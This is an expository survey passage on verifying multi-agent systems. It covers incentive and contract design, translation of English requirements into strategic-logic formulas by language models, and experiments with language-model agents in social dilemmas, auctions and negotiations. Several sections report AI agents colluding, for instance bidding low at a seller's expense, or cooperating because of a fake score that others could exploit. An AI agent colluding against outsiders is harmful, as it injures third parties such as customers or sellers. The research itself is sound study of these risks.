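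Hyland states that dynamic taxes can make φ true in every equilibrium exactly when the cost-free game has an equilibrium satisfying φ and some scheme removes all the equilibria that don't. The proof seems to have a gap, because it relies on a lemma about finite sets of strategy combinations, but a game can have infinitely many equilibria that don't satisfy φ. The complexity of deciding whether taxes can make φ true in every equilibrium is open for both static and dynamic taxes.

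In another of Hyland's models, goals are satisfied to a degree between −1 and 1, and incentives change the values that these degrees depend on. An incentive can then outweigh other considerations, as it does for the data link. Hyland reports that finding a suitable scheme is 2EXPTIME-complete for static incentives, and also for dynamic ones if the designer needs only one good equilibrium. If every equilibrium has to be good, his method for dynamic incentives takes triply exponential time in the worst case. He acknowledges that these problems would take too long to solve for large systems.

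### Enforcement and knowledge of preferences

Mutual sharing is in the core, but once agent 2 has shared, agent 1 still gains by grabbing. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that some outside mechanism makes agreements binding, but they don't specify it. It could be a contract, or software that lets each program read the other's code before acting. A contract that fines agents for grabbing deters them only if the fine exceeds 1. In that case the first remedy depends on the second, and someone has to be able to detect violations and collect the fine.

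Detection is rarely perfect. If the operator of the link notices only half of the grabbing, the charge must be above 2 for the expected charge to exceed 1. Suppose the operator also wrongly accuses a sharing agent in one round out of ten. Grabbing then raises the probability of a charge by only 0.4, so the charge must be above 2.5, and an agent that always shares is charged more than 0.25 per round on average. A high charge is therefore a poor substitute for good monitoring. Hyland also studies one-off games in which the designer observes only some of the agents' choices. Finding a suitable contract is no harder computationally than with full observation, but contracts may be able to achieve fewer goals.

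The designer must also know how much the agents gain by grabbing. Suppose the charge is 1.5, but an agent that grabs alone gets 6 instead of 4. If the other agent shares, grabbing now gives 4.5 after the charge, compared with 3 for sharing. If the other agent grabs, sharing is still better, at 0 compared with −0.5. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one agent grabs and pays the charge while the other shares and gets nothing. Mutual sharing would still be the only outcome in the core, because an agent that grabs on its own still can't guarantee itself more than 1. But a contract with a fine of 1.5 would no longer make the agents keep to mutual sharing.

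Agents could also provide the incentives themselves. Suppose each agent makes a binding promise to pay the other 1.5 if the other shares. Sharing is then the dominant strategy for both, the two payments cancel out, and each agent gets 3. No outside designer has to set the amount, but someone must still enforce the promises. Whether the agents would choose to make them is a separate question, which Hyland studies in a two-stage game where agents with limited resources first offer each other transfers and then act.

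### When a stable agreement is collusion

The same payoffs can describe a situation in which the designer should want the agents to grab. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are the pricing programs of two rival shops, and the resource is their customers. A shop shares the market by keeping its price high, and grabs by cutting its price to attract the other's customers. Agent 3 is a customer's purchasing program, which makes no choices. It gets 0 if both shops keep their prices high and 5 if at least one cuts its price.

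| Shops' choices | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only shop 1 cuts its price | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Only shop 2 cuts its price | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Both cut prices | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Keeping both prices high is still the only outcome in the core. The customer would prefer a different outcome but can't bring one about. A shop that cuts its price alone can't be sure of getting more than 3. The agreement that protected the data link is a cartel in this case, and a charge for price cuts would help enforce it.

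Pareto improvement doesn't distinguish the two cases either. For the shops alone, mutual price-cutting is wasteful, since both shops prefer 3 to 1. Once we include the customer, both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, because moving between them always makes somebody worse off.

The customer's interests don't affect the core because the customer has no power. Gutierrez and colleagues give a similar example with temporal goals, in which one agent chooses between two permanent states and reaches its goal in either. The second agent needs one state and the third needs the other, so one of these powerless agents always loses, yet both choices are in the core. In the market, if the customer could make a binding agreement to pay 2.5 to shop 1 for cutting its price, shop 1 would get at least 3.5 and the customer 2.5, whatever shop 2 did. Both would be better off than under the cartel, so the cartel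 would no longer be in the core. In practice, thousands of separate customers would find such a deal hard to organise.

A specification that requires only a stable agreement between the shops would therefore accept collusion. It needs a further clause to protect outsiders, which for this market is:

*In every core outcome, the customer gets at least 5.*

The baseline of 5 is what the customer gets when the shops compete. For customers who buy repeatedly from shops with temporal goals, the designer could check whether "always (the customer pays no more than the competitive price)" holds in every core outcome. The clause is false in the table above, so the designer learns that the stable agreement is harmful, but the check doesn't prevent it. The designer could prevent it by fining each shop more than 2 whenever both keep their prices high. Each shop would then get less than 1 from the cartel,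 and mutual price-cutting would be the only outcome in the core. To apply the fine, the regulator would have to distinguish a high price from a price that reflects high costs.

Agents can harm outsiders without any agreement between them. In an example from Hyland, two firms share a river with a village downstream. In each round, a firm gets 0.4 if it discharges its waste and 0.2 if it cleans it first, whatever the other firm does. If both keep discharging, the river eventually becomes permanently unusable. This isn't a problem for the firms, so a designer who modelled only them would find no dilemma to solve. A designer who also modelled the village could see the need to charge firms more than 0.2 for discharging, which would make cleaning the better choice for each firm.

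The clause can also be too strict, because useful cooperation often harms somebody. If two small delivery companies pool their vans and lower their prices, a larger rival may lose business. A clause that protected every outsider's current payoff would forbid this, although customers benefit and most people would call it competition. The designer must decide whose interests the clause protects and what baseline to measure harm against. The designer can't decide this from the cooperating agents' payoffs, which are the same for the data link and for the cartel.

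## From a plain-language requirement to a strategic formula

People usually write requirements in English, but a model checker needs a formula. An English sentence about what several agents can do often has more than one translation. Take "the agents can prevent a breach", where the agents are two guards, 1 and 2. It could mean that each guard can do so alone:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩ always not-breach and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ always not-breach

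Or it could mean that they can do so together:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ always not-breach

A model with two states, "safe" and "breach", is enough to separate the two readings. Suppose a building has two doors and each guard is responsible for one. In every round, each guard chooses to watch or rest. From "safe", their choices lead to these next states:

| | Guard 2 watches | Guard 2 rests |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 watches | safe | breach |
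| Guard 1 rests | breach | breach |

After a breach, the state no longer changes. The joint formula is true at "safe" because both guards can watch in every round. But the first formula is false, because either guard may rest and the other can't prevent a breach alone.

If one guard can prevent a breach alone, the pair can too, so the individual reading is the stronger requirement. If the designer wants each guard to back up the other but the translator produces the joint formula, the checker can accept a building that needs both guards awake, and a breach becomes possible when one falls asleep. The opposite mistake is safer but wasteful, since the checker may reject a building that does what the designer wanted.

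For requirements about what agents cannot do, the joint reading is stronger. "The thieves cannot open the vault" might mean only that no thief can open it alone. On that reading, a vault that needs two keys meets the requirement even if two thieves hold one key each and can open it together.

### A collection of translated requirements

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested how well language models translate English requirements into ATL and ATL\*. They knew of no public collection of such translations, so two experts wrote 1,100 examples by hand, and three reviewers checked them. The examples vary the English wording, using phrases such as "sooner or later" and "in due course" for "eventually". Some use constructions that make the agents or their goals harder to identify:

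- **Right dislocation** puts the agents at the end, as in "They can eventually ensure the game ends, the players."
- **Left dislocation** starts with something else, as in "The vending machine, Mary can ensure it will work."
- **Verb phrase ellipsis** leaves out a goal that the sentence has already mentioned, as in "and the rover can too".
- **Right node raising** shares one goal between two agents, as in "Bob can, but Albert cannot, keep the machine running."
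- **Quantifier scope ambiguity** leaves open how a word like "every" applies, as in "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area."

The example of ellipsis begins "The drone can guarantee that it will return to base sooner or later". The experts translate the whole sentence as:

⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ eventually "at base" and ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩ eventually "at base"

Merging the two halves into ⟨⟨Drone, Rover⟩⟩ eventually "at base" would be a mistake, because that formula can be true even when the drone can't guarantee its own return. For example, if the drone can't land until the rover opens the hangar, the two can get the drone back to base by cooperating, but the drone can't do it alone.

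The experts' formula has its own weakness, because it uses the same basic fact, "at base", for both vehicles. If this fact means that the drone is at base, the second half of the formula means that the rover can bring the drone home. Most readers would take the plain-language sentence to mean that the rover can return itself. Using two separate facts, "drone at base" and "rover at base", would remove the ambiguity.

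For sentences with quantifier scope ambiguity, the collection includes one formula for what each agent can do alone and another for what they can do together, and a translator must produce both. This requirement is questionable for sentences with "every", since English speakers normally take "every rover can" to be about each rover separately. "The rovers can" is more clearly ambiguous. But producing both is useful, because the designer can check both and only has to choose between them if the results differ.

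### Small trained models and large prompted ones

Aruta and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models on 765 of the examples. These models have 3 to 7 billion parameters and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. For comparison, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 the same instructions without further training. They also tested whether including seven worked examples in the prompt helped. The table shows the share of correct translations on 218 sentences not used for training.

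| Model | Instructions only | With worked examples | Fine-tuned, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.84 | – |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

With 218 test sentences, each score has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the best fine-tuned model and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied. A company with confidential requirements could therefore run a small model on its own computers and expect similar accuracy. But every model had to answer in one attempt without reasoning step by step, so the larger models might do better in normal use.

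Ambiguous sentences caused many of the remaining errors. On sentences with a single reading, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and the fine-tuned models scored between 0.85 and 0.88. On the 31 sentences that required two formulas, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, Qwen-Coder-7B 0.63 and Mistral-7B 0.27. The models often gave just one reading or merged the two into one formula. Such mistakes could lead a checker to accept the building with two guards when the designer wanted a backup.

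Even the best scores are low for a tool that supports verification. If each translation has a 0.84 chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all ten requirements in a ten-requirement specification are translated correctly is about 17%.

### Judging whether a translation is correct

A correct translation can differ from the experts' formula, for example by using "patient discharged" where they wrote "discharged". Aruta and colleagues therefore counted a translation as correct if it matched the experts' formula apart from details such as spacing, or if a language model classified it as having the same meaning. They didn't test for logical equivalence, because a program that compares formulas would treat two differently named facts as different even when they are meant to be the same.

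They compared the verdicts of six language models, used as judges, with those of two human experts on 598 translations. The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts most often, in 82% of cases, so they used its verdicts for the main results. GPT-4.1 agreed in 73%, GPT-5.4 in 57% and GPT-5.2 in 51%. They deliberately chose many translations on which the judges disagreed, so these rates are probably lower than on a typical set.

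GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 erred mostly by rejecting harmless name changes. GPT-5.4 accepted only 63% of the translations it had itself produced with worked examples, whereas Llama accepted 86%. The results show that a good translator can be a poor judge, but they are thin evidence for Aruta and colleagues' broader conclusion that stronger generators are less reliable judges. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 served as both translators and judges, and their translation scores were almost equal.

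The choice of judge also affects the ranking. If we average the verdicts of all six judges, Qwen-Coder-7B scores 0.73 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.68, so the small model ranks higher.

The experts also seem to have misjudged one translation. The requirement was that a request remain pending until someone supplies a missing detail. A model reversed the two sides of "until", and all six judges rejected its translation. The experts first disagreed and then accepted it. By ATL's definition, "detail supplied until request pending" is true as soon as the request is pending, even if nobody ever supplies the detail. This one case barely affects the scores, but it shows that even specialists can miss an error in a formula.

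### What the user still has to supply

Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The user types a requirement in English, the translator returns a formula, and VITAMIN checks that the formula is well formed before evaluating it. This check catches errors such as a missing bracket, but it can't catch a wrong reading of "the agents can prevent a breach", because the formula for the wrong reading is also well formed.

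VITAMIN also needs a model of the system. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, describe how it guides users without training in logic through creating one. The user enters the agents, states and actions, and then the transitions that the actions cause. VITAMIN draws the resulting graph for the user to check. For the building, the user would have to enter the two guards, the states "safe" and "breach", the actions "watch" and "rest", and the fact that a single resting guard leads to a breach, almost none of which is in the sentence "the agents can prevent a breach".

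The user must also make sure that the formula and the model use the same names. If the model has the fact "discharged" and the translator writes "patient discharged", a program may not match the two, though a human reader can. Similarly, a checker that treats unknown facts as false would find "always not-breach" true of any building whose model uses the word "intrusion" instead of "breach". The strict judges were wrong about meaning, but the differences they objected to can matter in practice.

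Matching names also need defined meanings. "Breach" could mean that a door is unlocked or that an intruder is inside. For language-model agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using states that record an agent's task, memory and past tool use, along with facts such as whether personal data has been exposed. Somebody must still decide, for example, whether a customer's first name in an internal log counts as exposed personal data.

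Language models can help build the model too, but their drafts need checking. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews seven articles on using language models to generate models for model checkers, and reports that some researchers corrected the models by hand before checking them. Deng, Wang and Savani found that language models given only worked examples struggled to turn descriptions of games into formal descriptions, especially when players see only part of what is happening. If one language model writes both the model and the formula, it may misinterpret the description and make the same mistake in both, and the checker will then find that they agree.

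### Requirements about what agents will do

ATL formulas don't express preferences, so translating a requirement into ATL loses anything it says about what agents will want to do. "The guards will prevent a breach" might become ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ always not-breach, which stays true even if both guards would rather rest. The empty-coalition version, ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ always not-breach, is too strong because it is false even if both guards care about the building and would never rest.

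The designer needs either a formula that accounts for the guards' preferences, for example in a logic that adds preferences to ATL, or a check that no equilibrium leads to a breach. Aruta and colleagues leave these more expressive languages, and requirements about knowledge, for future work.

A translator can hide this loss by turning a preference into a basic fact. One of the seven worked examples adapts a line from the military writer Sun Tzu about an army that does not wish to fight. Its formula contains the fact "wish to fight", but nothing in ATL connects this fact to what the army chooses, so a model checker treats it like any other fact, such as "the gate is open".

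### Proposing strategies that a checker can reject

Language models can also propose strategies for an existing formula. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, did this for natural strategies, which are short lists of rules that people can follow. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. For example, a guard's strategy might be "if the alarm is ringing, watch; otherwise, rest". The formula limits the total length of the conditions in the coalition's rules.

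As with the memoryless strategies for the safe, a checker can test one candidate quickly, but the number of candidates grows exponentially. Here it grows with the permitted length of the conditions. Aruta and colleagues therefore had the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B propose a strategy and used VITAMIN to check it. If VITAMIN rejected the proposal but an ATL check showed that the coalition had some winning strategy, simple or not, Qwen3-32B received an explanation of the error and could try again.

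They built a collection of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The system was right in 92% of these cases, meaning that it either proposed a strategy that VITAMIN accepted or proposed nothing when the ATL check showed that no winning strategy existed. In 41 cases the language model's final proposal was wrong, and in 72 it proposed nothing although the ATL check found that a winning strategy existed. Some of these 72 answers may have been correct, because a coalition can have a complicated winning strategy but no simple one. However, the figures exclude 51 cases in which the language model ran out of space for its answer. Counting these as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%.

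The system also handled larger problems than NatSTV, an existing tool that searches through the possible strategies. NatSTV took about 312 seconds on a model with 12 states and ran out of time on one with 14. The new system took about 200 seconds on a model with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents. However, an exhaustive search that finishes without finding a simple strategy proves that none exists, whereas the language model may have missed one unless the ATL check has ruled out every strategy.

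VITAMIN could reject all 41 wrong proposals because it tests each one against the model and the formula, without relying on the language model's judgement. In the building, for example, the language model might propose that guard 1 always watches and guard 2 always rests. VITAMIN would find that this leads to a breach and reject it.

The checker cannot catch an error in the formula because it tests strategies against that formula. Suppose again that the designer wants each guard to back up the other, but the translator writes ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ always not-breach. The language model proposes that both guards always watch, and VITAMIN correctly certifies this strategy. Neither the formula nor the model of the guards includes the backup requirement.

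Only the designer can catch this error, but they can do it without reading ATL. The translator could look for a small model in which the possible readings give different results, such as the building with two doors, and ask, "Should this building pass if a breach follows whenever one guard rests?" A designer who wants a backup would answer no, and the translator could then discard the joint formula.

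## Language-model agents in social dilemmas: testing the assumption of rationality

Even with the right formula and an accurate model of the system, a designer who relies on equilibrium analysis still assumes that the agents pursue the payoffs in the model and choose sensibly. We can find out only by experiment whether this is true of language-model agents, which are large language models that choose actions or send messages on someone's behalf. Many of these experiments use social dilemmas, in which agents who each act in their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated, as when two programs both grab a shared data link.

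### Six models and five games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in five games, which they played against each other and against copies of themselves, making more than 50,000 decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering. All date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

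Four of the games are social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs here are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps one point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half of it back.
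- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
- **Trust game.** Player 1 decides whether to invest more in player 2's business, while player 2 decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. Player 2 always gains by keeping the returns, and if player 2 does so, player 1 does better by not investing more.

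The fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a baseline. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in this game, but cooperating is risky for a player who isn't sure the other will cooperate too.

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected in the four dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, defecting only requires avoiding a dominated strategy. The other two dilemmas require repeated elimination of dominated strategies, which lowers the price in the Traveller's Dilemma from 5 to 2 one step at a time. The recent models' choices therefore match what game theory predicts for players who know that the others are rational too.

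The models may have recognised the games rather than worked this out for themselves. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but in a transcript from the paper, Gemini 3 Flash recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas. It sometimes identified an action as dominant but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

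### Four mechanisms and one theorem

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism to the games, all of which still let agents act as they would in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each one can make cooperation stable.

In a **repeated game**, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout gives each player an expected total of 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.64 × 2 + ... = 10. A player who defects in the first round gets 3, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 7.

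Under **Reputation**, each player meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. The extra information lets the player tell an agent that defected to punish a cheat from one that cheated a cooperator.

**Mediation** lets a player delegate its choice to a mediator whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself, and if the other player delegates, it gives a payoff of 2 instead of at most 1.

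**Contracts** transfer points between players depending on what they do. If anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player, each player ends up with 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

Each agent wrote and proposed a mediator or contract, all the agents voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winner became available in the game. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

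Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four kinds of mechanism. If every player strictly prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then the game with the mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of that combination. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. In each case, the proof has everyone follow the preferred combination and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it.

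With complete records, this equilibrium is subgame-perfect, so the agents would be willing to carry out their threats. The simpler reputation system guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker condition. The same is true of the tested versions of repetition and reputation, because agents saw only the last three rounds.

### How much cooperation the mechanisms produced

The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper.

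| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
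| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because the other mechanisms did much worse in the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game. In the stag hunt, the order was almost reversed. The models averaged 4.96 and 4.89 points with the two reputation systems, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. A designer therefore can't choose a mechanism from the average score alone. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

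The last column comes from a simulation of what might happen if users switched to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average against the current mix. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score falls even closer to 0. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate with each other earn the most and take over. The column has no figures for reputation because agents changed partners every round, so the researchers couldn't assign a payoff to each pairing of models.

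The simulation changes only how common the six models are. None of them learns, and no new competitor enters. A model trained to exploit cooperative partners might do better than all six, and Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists this among the questions still to be tested. There are already signs that an agent can do badly even when the group average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, however.

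### Why agents may miss a cooperative equilibrium

The theorem gives the same basic assurance for every mechanism, yet the average scores range from 0.227 to 0.801. As Tewolde points out, proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists doesn't establish whether a language model will recognise it, choose it or carry it out correctly. Unconditional defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. A designer using rational verification would therefore find that, under every mechanism, the agents cooperate in at least one equilibrium but not in all of them. The designer couldn't learn from this that contracts work much better than reputation for these agents.

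One plausible explanation is that the mechanisms require different amounts of trust in what others will do. Once everyone has signed the contract described above, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. With a good mediator, delegating leaves a player no worse off even if the other player refuses. Under repetition, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner will return the favour, and under reputation, only if future strangers will read the record correctly. The average scores follow this order. Tewolde suggests the related reason that a contract makes the changed incentives explicit, while a reputation system leaves agents to interpret long histories.

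The models' behaviour under reputation supports both explanations. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought no reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also cooperated more under reputation when another round was less likely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they calculate the value of future rounds, since agents have less reason to protect their reputation when they expect fewer rounds.

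A different design might change the ranking. Tewolde acknowledges that the vote may have helped contracts and mediation, because one good proposal is often enough for the whole group. In the trust game, most models' contract proposals made cooperation a stable choice only half to two-thirds of the time. The reputation systems had no comparable step for agreeing on what counts as a good record.

Tewolde also describes a follow-up experiment in which agents received a score for how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary one. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score may look rational in a test, but anyone who can fake the score can exploit it.

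### Agents that cooperated over several rounds

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language-model agents tend to cooperate. In one game, copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network link. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share proportional to it. Suppose there are two agents and each values the whole link at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half the link, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the link but gains 0.9. Over ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result.

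The main difference from *CoopEval* is the prompt. Yao and colleagues told the agents that everyone would save money if they all lowered their bids, and suggested signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. Because the prompt included this strategy, the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have found it themselves. When asked only to maximise profit in the current round, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium. When asked to maximise total profit over many rounds but given no hints, they changed their actions slowly and the result depended on where they started.

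The models in *CoopEval* defected in single-round games but cooperated much more when the games were repeated, so the two studies don't contradict each other. *CoopEval* also tested mixed groups of models, whereas each agent in the link game faced a copy of the same model.

Because the agents knew when the game would end, their cooperation over ten rounds still differs from what equilibrium analysis predicts for purely self-interested players. In the last round, cooperating cannot affect later play, so each agent should play its equilibrium action. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same argument applies back to the first. In a second game, in which the agents chose quantities, Yao and colleagues found that they cooperated for most of the rounds and became more selfish only in the last two. Backward reasoning from purely selfish payoffs would not predict the early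 cooperation, and unconditional altruism would not explain why the agents became more selfish at the end.

Yao and colleagues call the low-bid result a social optimum without counting the seller of the capacity. When both bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the agents' combined gain rises from 1 to 1.8 and the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The agents gain exactly what the seller loses, much as shops in a cartel gain at their customers' expense.

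### Do language models have preferences?

In all these games, the researchers chose the payoffs and asked the models to act as if they cared about them. But the logics of preference and strategy assume that each agent actually has a transitive ranking of outcomes, and that this ranking doesn't depend on the wording of the options.

There is some evidence that language models are becoming more like this. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured models' choices between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had clearer preferences, gave more consistent answers when the wording changed, and violated transitivity less often. The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices using a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility plus random variation and so predicts how often an agent will choose one outcome over another. The fitted utilities predicted preferences in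 held-out comparisons more accurately for larger language models.

This result is weaker than it may seem. The accuracy measure records only which option the model favoured, so a model that chooses an option 55% of the time counts the same as one that always chooses it. The difference matters if the agent makes the choice only once. Answers to questions about outcomes may also fail to predict what an agent does when it is working on a task. Even if a model has a coherent utility function, that function may not be the one the designer wrote into the payoff table.

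Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, are more sceptical that models have stable preferences. They note that the framing of a task, or the role the prompt suggests, can dramatically change how current models behave towards other agents. They also argue that it isn't clear what preferences models have. Researchers can pay human subjects for doing well, but a model has no use for money, so researchers have to rely on it to play a role or train it to value some reward.

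A preference is also hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose an agent gives up some of its own points to help a copy of itself. It might care about the copy for its own sake, or it might help only because the copy shares its goals. If the copy's goals changed, only an agent with the first motive would go on helping. Perrault and Wilder therefore propose changing one condition at a time, such as whether the other agent will find out about the help. If this changes the agent's behaviour, the agent is probably helping partly in the hope of getting something in return. They applied such tests to several frontier models and found that the models' behaviour had substantively different causes. A specification based only on the observed choices could therefore hold for one model in new conditions and fail for another.

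Random variation in an agent's choices matters even when its ranking of the options is consistent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied agents that sort themselves into teams. A set of teams is stable if no agent would rather move to another team or work alone. Guo and colleagues assigned each team a value based on its members' skills and estimated how large a difference in value had to be before an agent reliably chose the better team. This threshold was about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3, but the smallest differences in the game were about 0.08. Their theorem guarantees a stable set of teams only if the threshold is below half the smallest difference, about 0.04, so it doesn't apply to these agents.

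They also derived a probabilistic bound that depends on consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked to compare the same two teams again. For example, if each of ten close comparisons independently comes out as expected with probability 0.95, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. In 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, the agents formed stable teams in 42% of cases with ordinary prompts, 58% when asked to reason step by step, and 73% with a prompt that guided them through comparing teams.

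These models are old, and current ones may be more consistent. The threshold also measures how well the agents' choices fit values that the researchers calculated. An agent that consistently preferred a different team would look irrational by this measure, although Guo and colleagues point out that consistent agents can form stable teams even when they choose badly. The prompt is part of the system a designer needs to test, because the same model with different instructions may need a different preference order in the specification, or may not have one stable enough to use.

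### Checking messages during a negotiation

If designers can't predict what the agents will do, they can still check each message before it takes effect. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a program that checks the messages between two negotiating agents in this way. It works with Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced in 2025 that specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages but doesn't restrict the content of their deals.

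The designer writes down the permitted types of message and the rules they must follow. In a negotiation, for example, turn numbers must increase by one, the deadline can't change, and the shares of each item can't add up to more than the whole. If a message breaks a strict rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is permitted but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the program adds a warning and lets it through. In an auction, the program blocks bids sent to rivals before bidding closes. This enforces a requirement about what agents know, at least if they have no other way to communicate.

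Albayaydh and Zhao tested the program on a trade with two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and agent 2 values them the other way round. The best deal gives all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. They ran 30 negotiations in each condition with two small open-weight models. The table shows the average share of the maximum value in negotiations that ended in a deal, with the standard deviation in brackets.

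| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 0.753 (0.102) | 0.761 (0.093) |
| Fixed message format, no checks | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.835 (0.066) |
| Fixed message format with checks | 0.782 (0.083) | 0.828 (0.058) |

In free conversation, both models did about as well as they would have by splitting everything equally. With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal, compared with at least 90% in free conversation. The checks made results more predictable for the smaller model. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for the larger one, but with 30 negotiations per condition, that difference is too small to rule out chance. The larger model's average value was also slightly lower with the checks. An equal split breaks none of the rules, so the program does not stop the agents from agreeing to a poor deal.

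They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bid does better than bidding one's true value. The item was worth 90 to one bidder, and 65 and 40 to the others. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and bid its true value only once. The bidder with the highest value still won every time, so a designer who monitored only the results would have missed the difference between the models.

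Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of truthful bidding doesn't automatically carry over to language-model agents. But the inaccurate bids didn't reduce the payoff in this auction, since any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. Under R-ATL's strict definition, a bid of 75 isn't a dominated strategy, because it sometimes earns the same payoff as a bid of 90. It would miss a profitable purchase only if a rival bid between 75 and 90.

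In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The prompts for the different conditions turned out to be the same, so this result doesn't show whether a fixed format or checks would help.

Checking messages as they arrive takes much less computation than model checking, because the program follows only the negotiation that is actually taking place. It can detect that an agent has broken a rule, but following a single negotiation doesn't let it confirm that the agents will eventually reach a deal. It also can't evaluate an ability formula or check for an equilibrium, because both depend on what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

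### The limits of proofs about language-model agents

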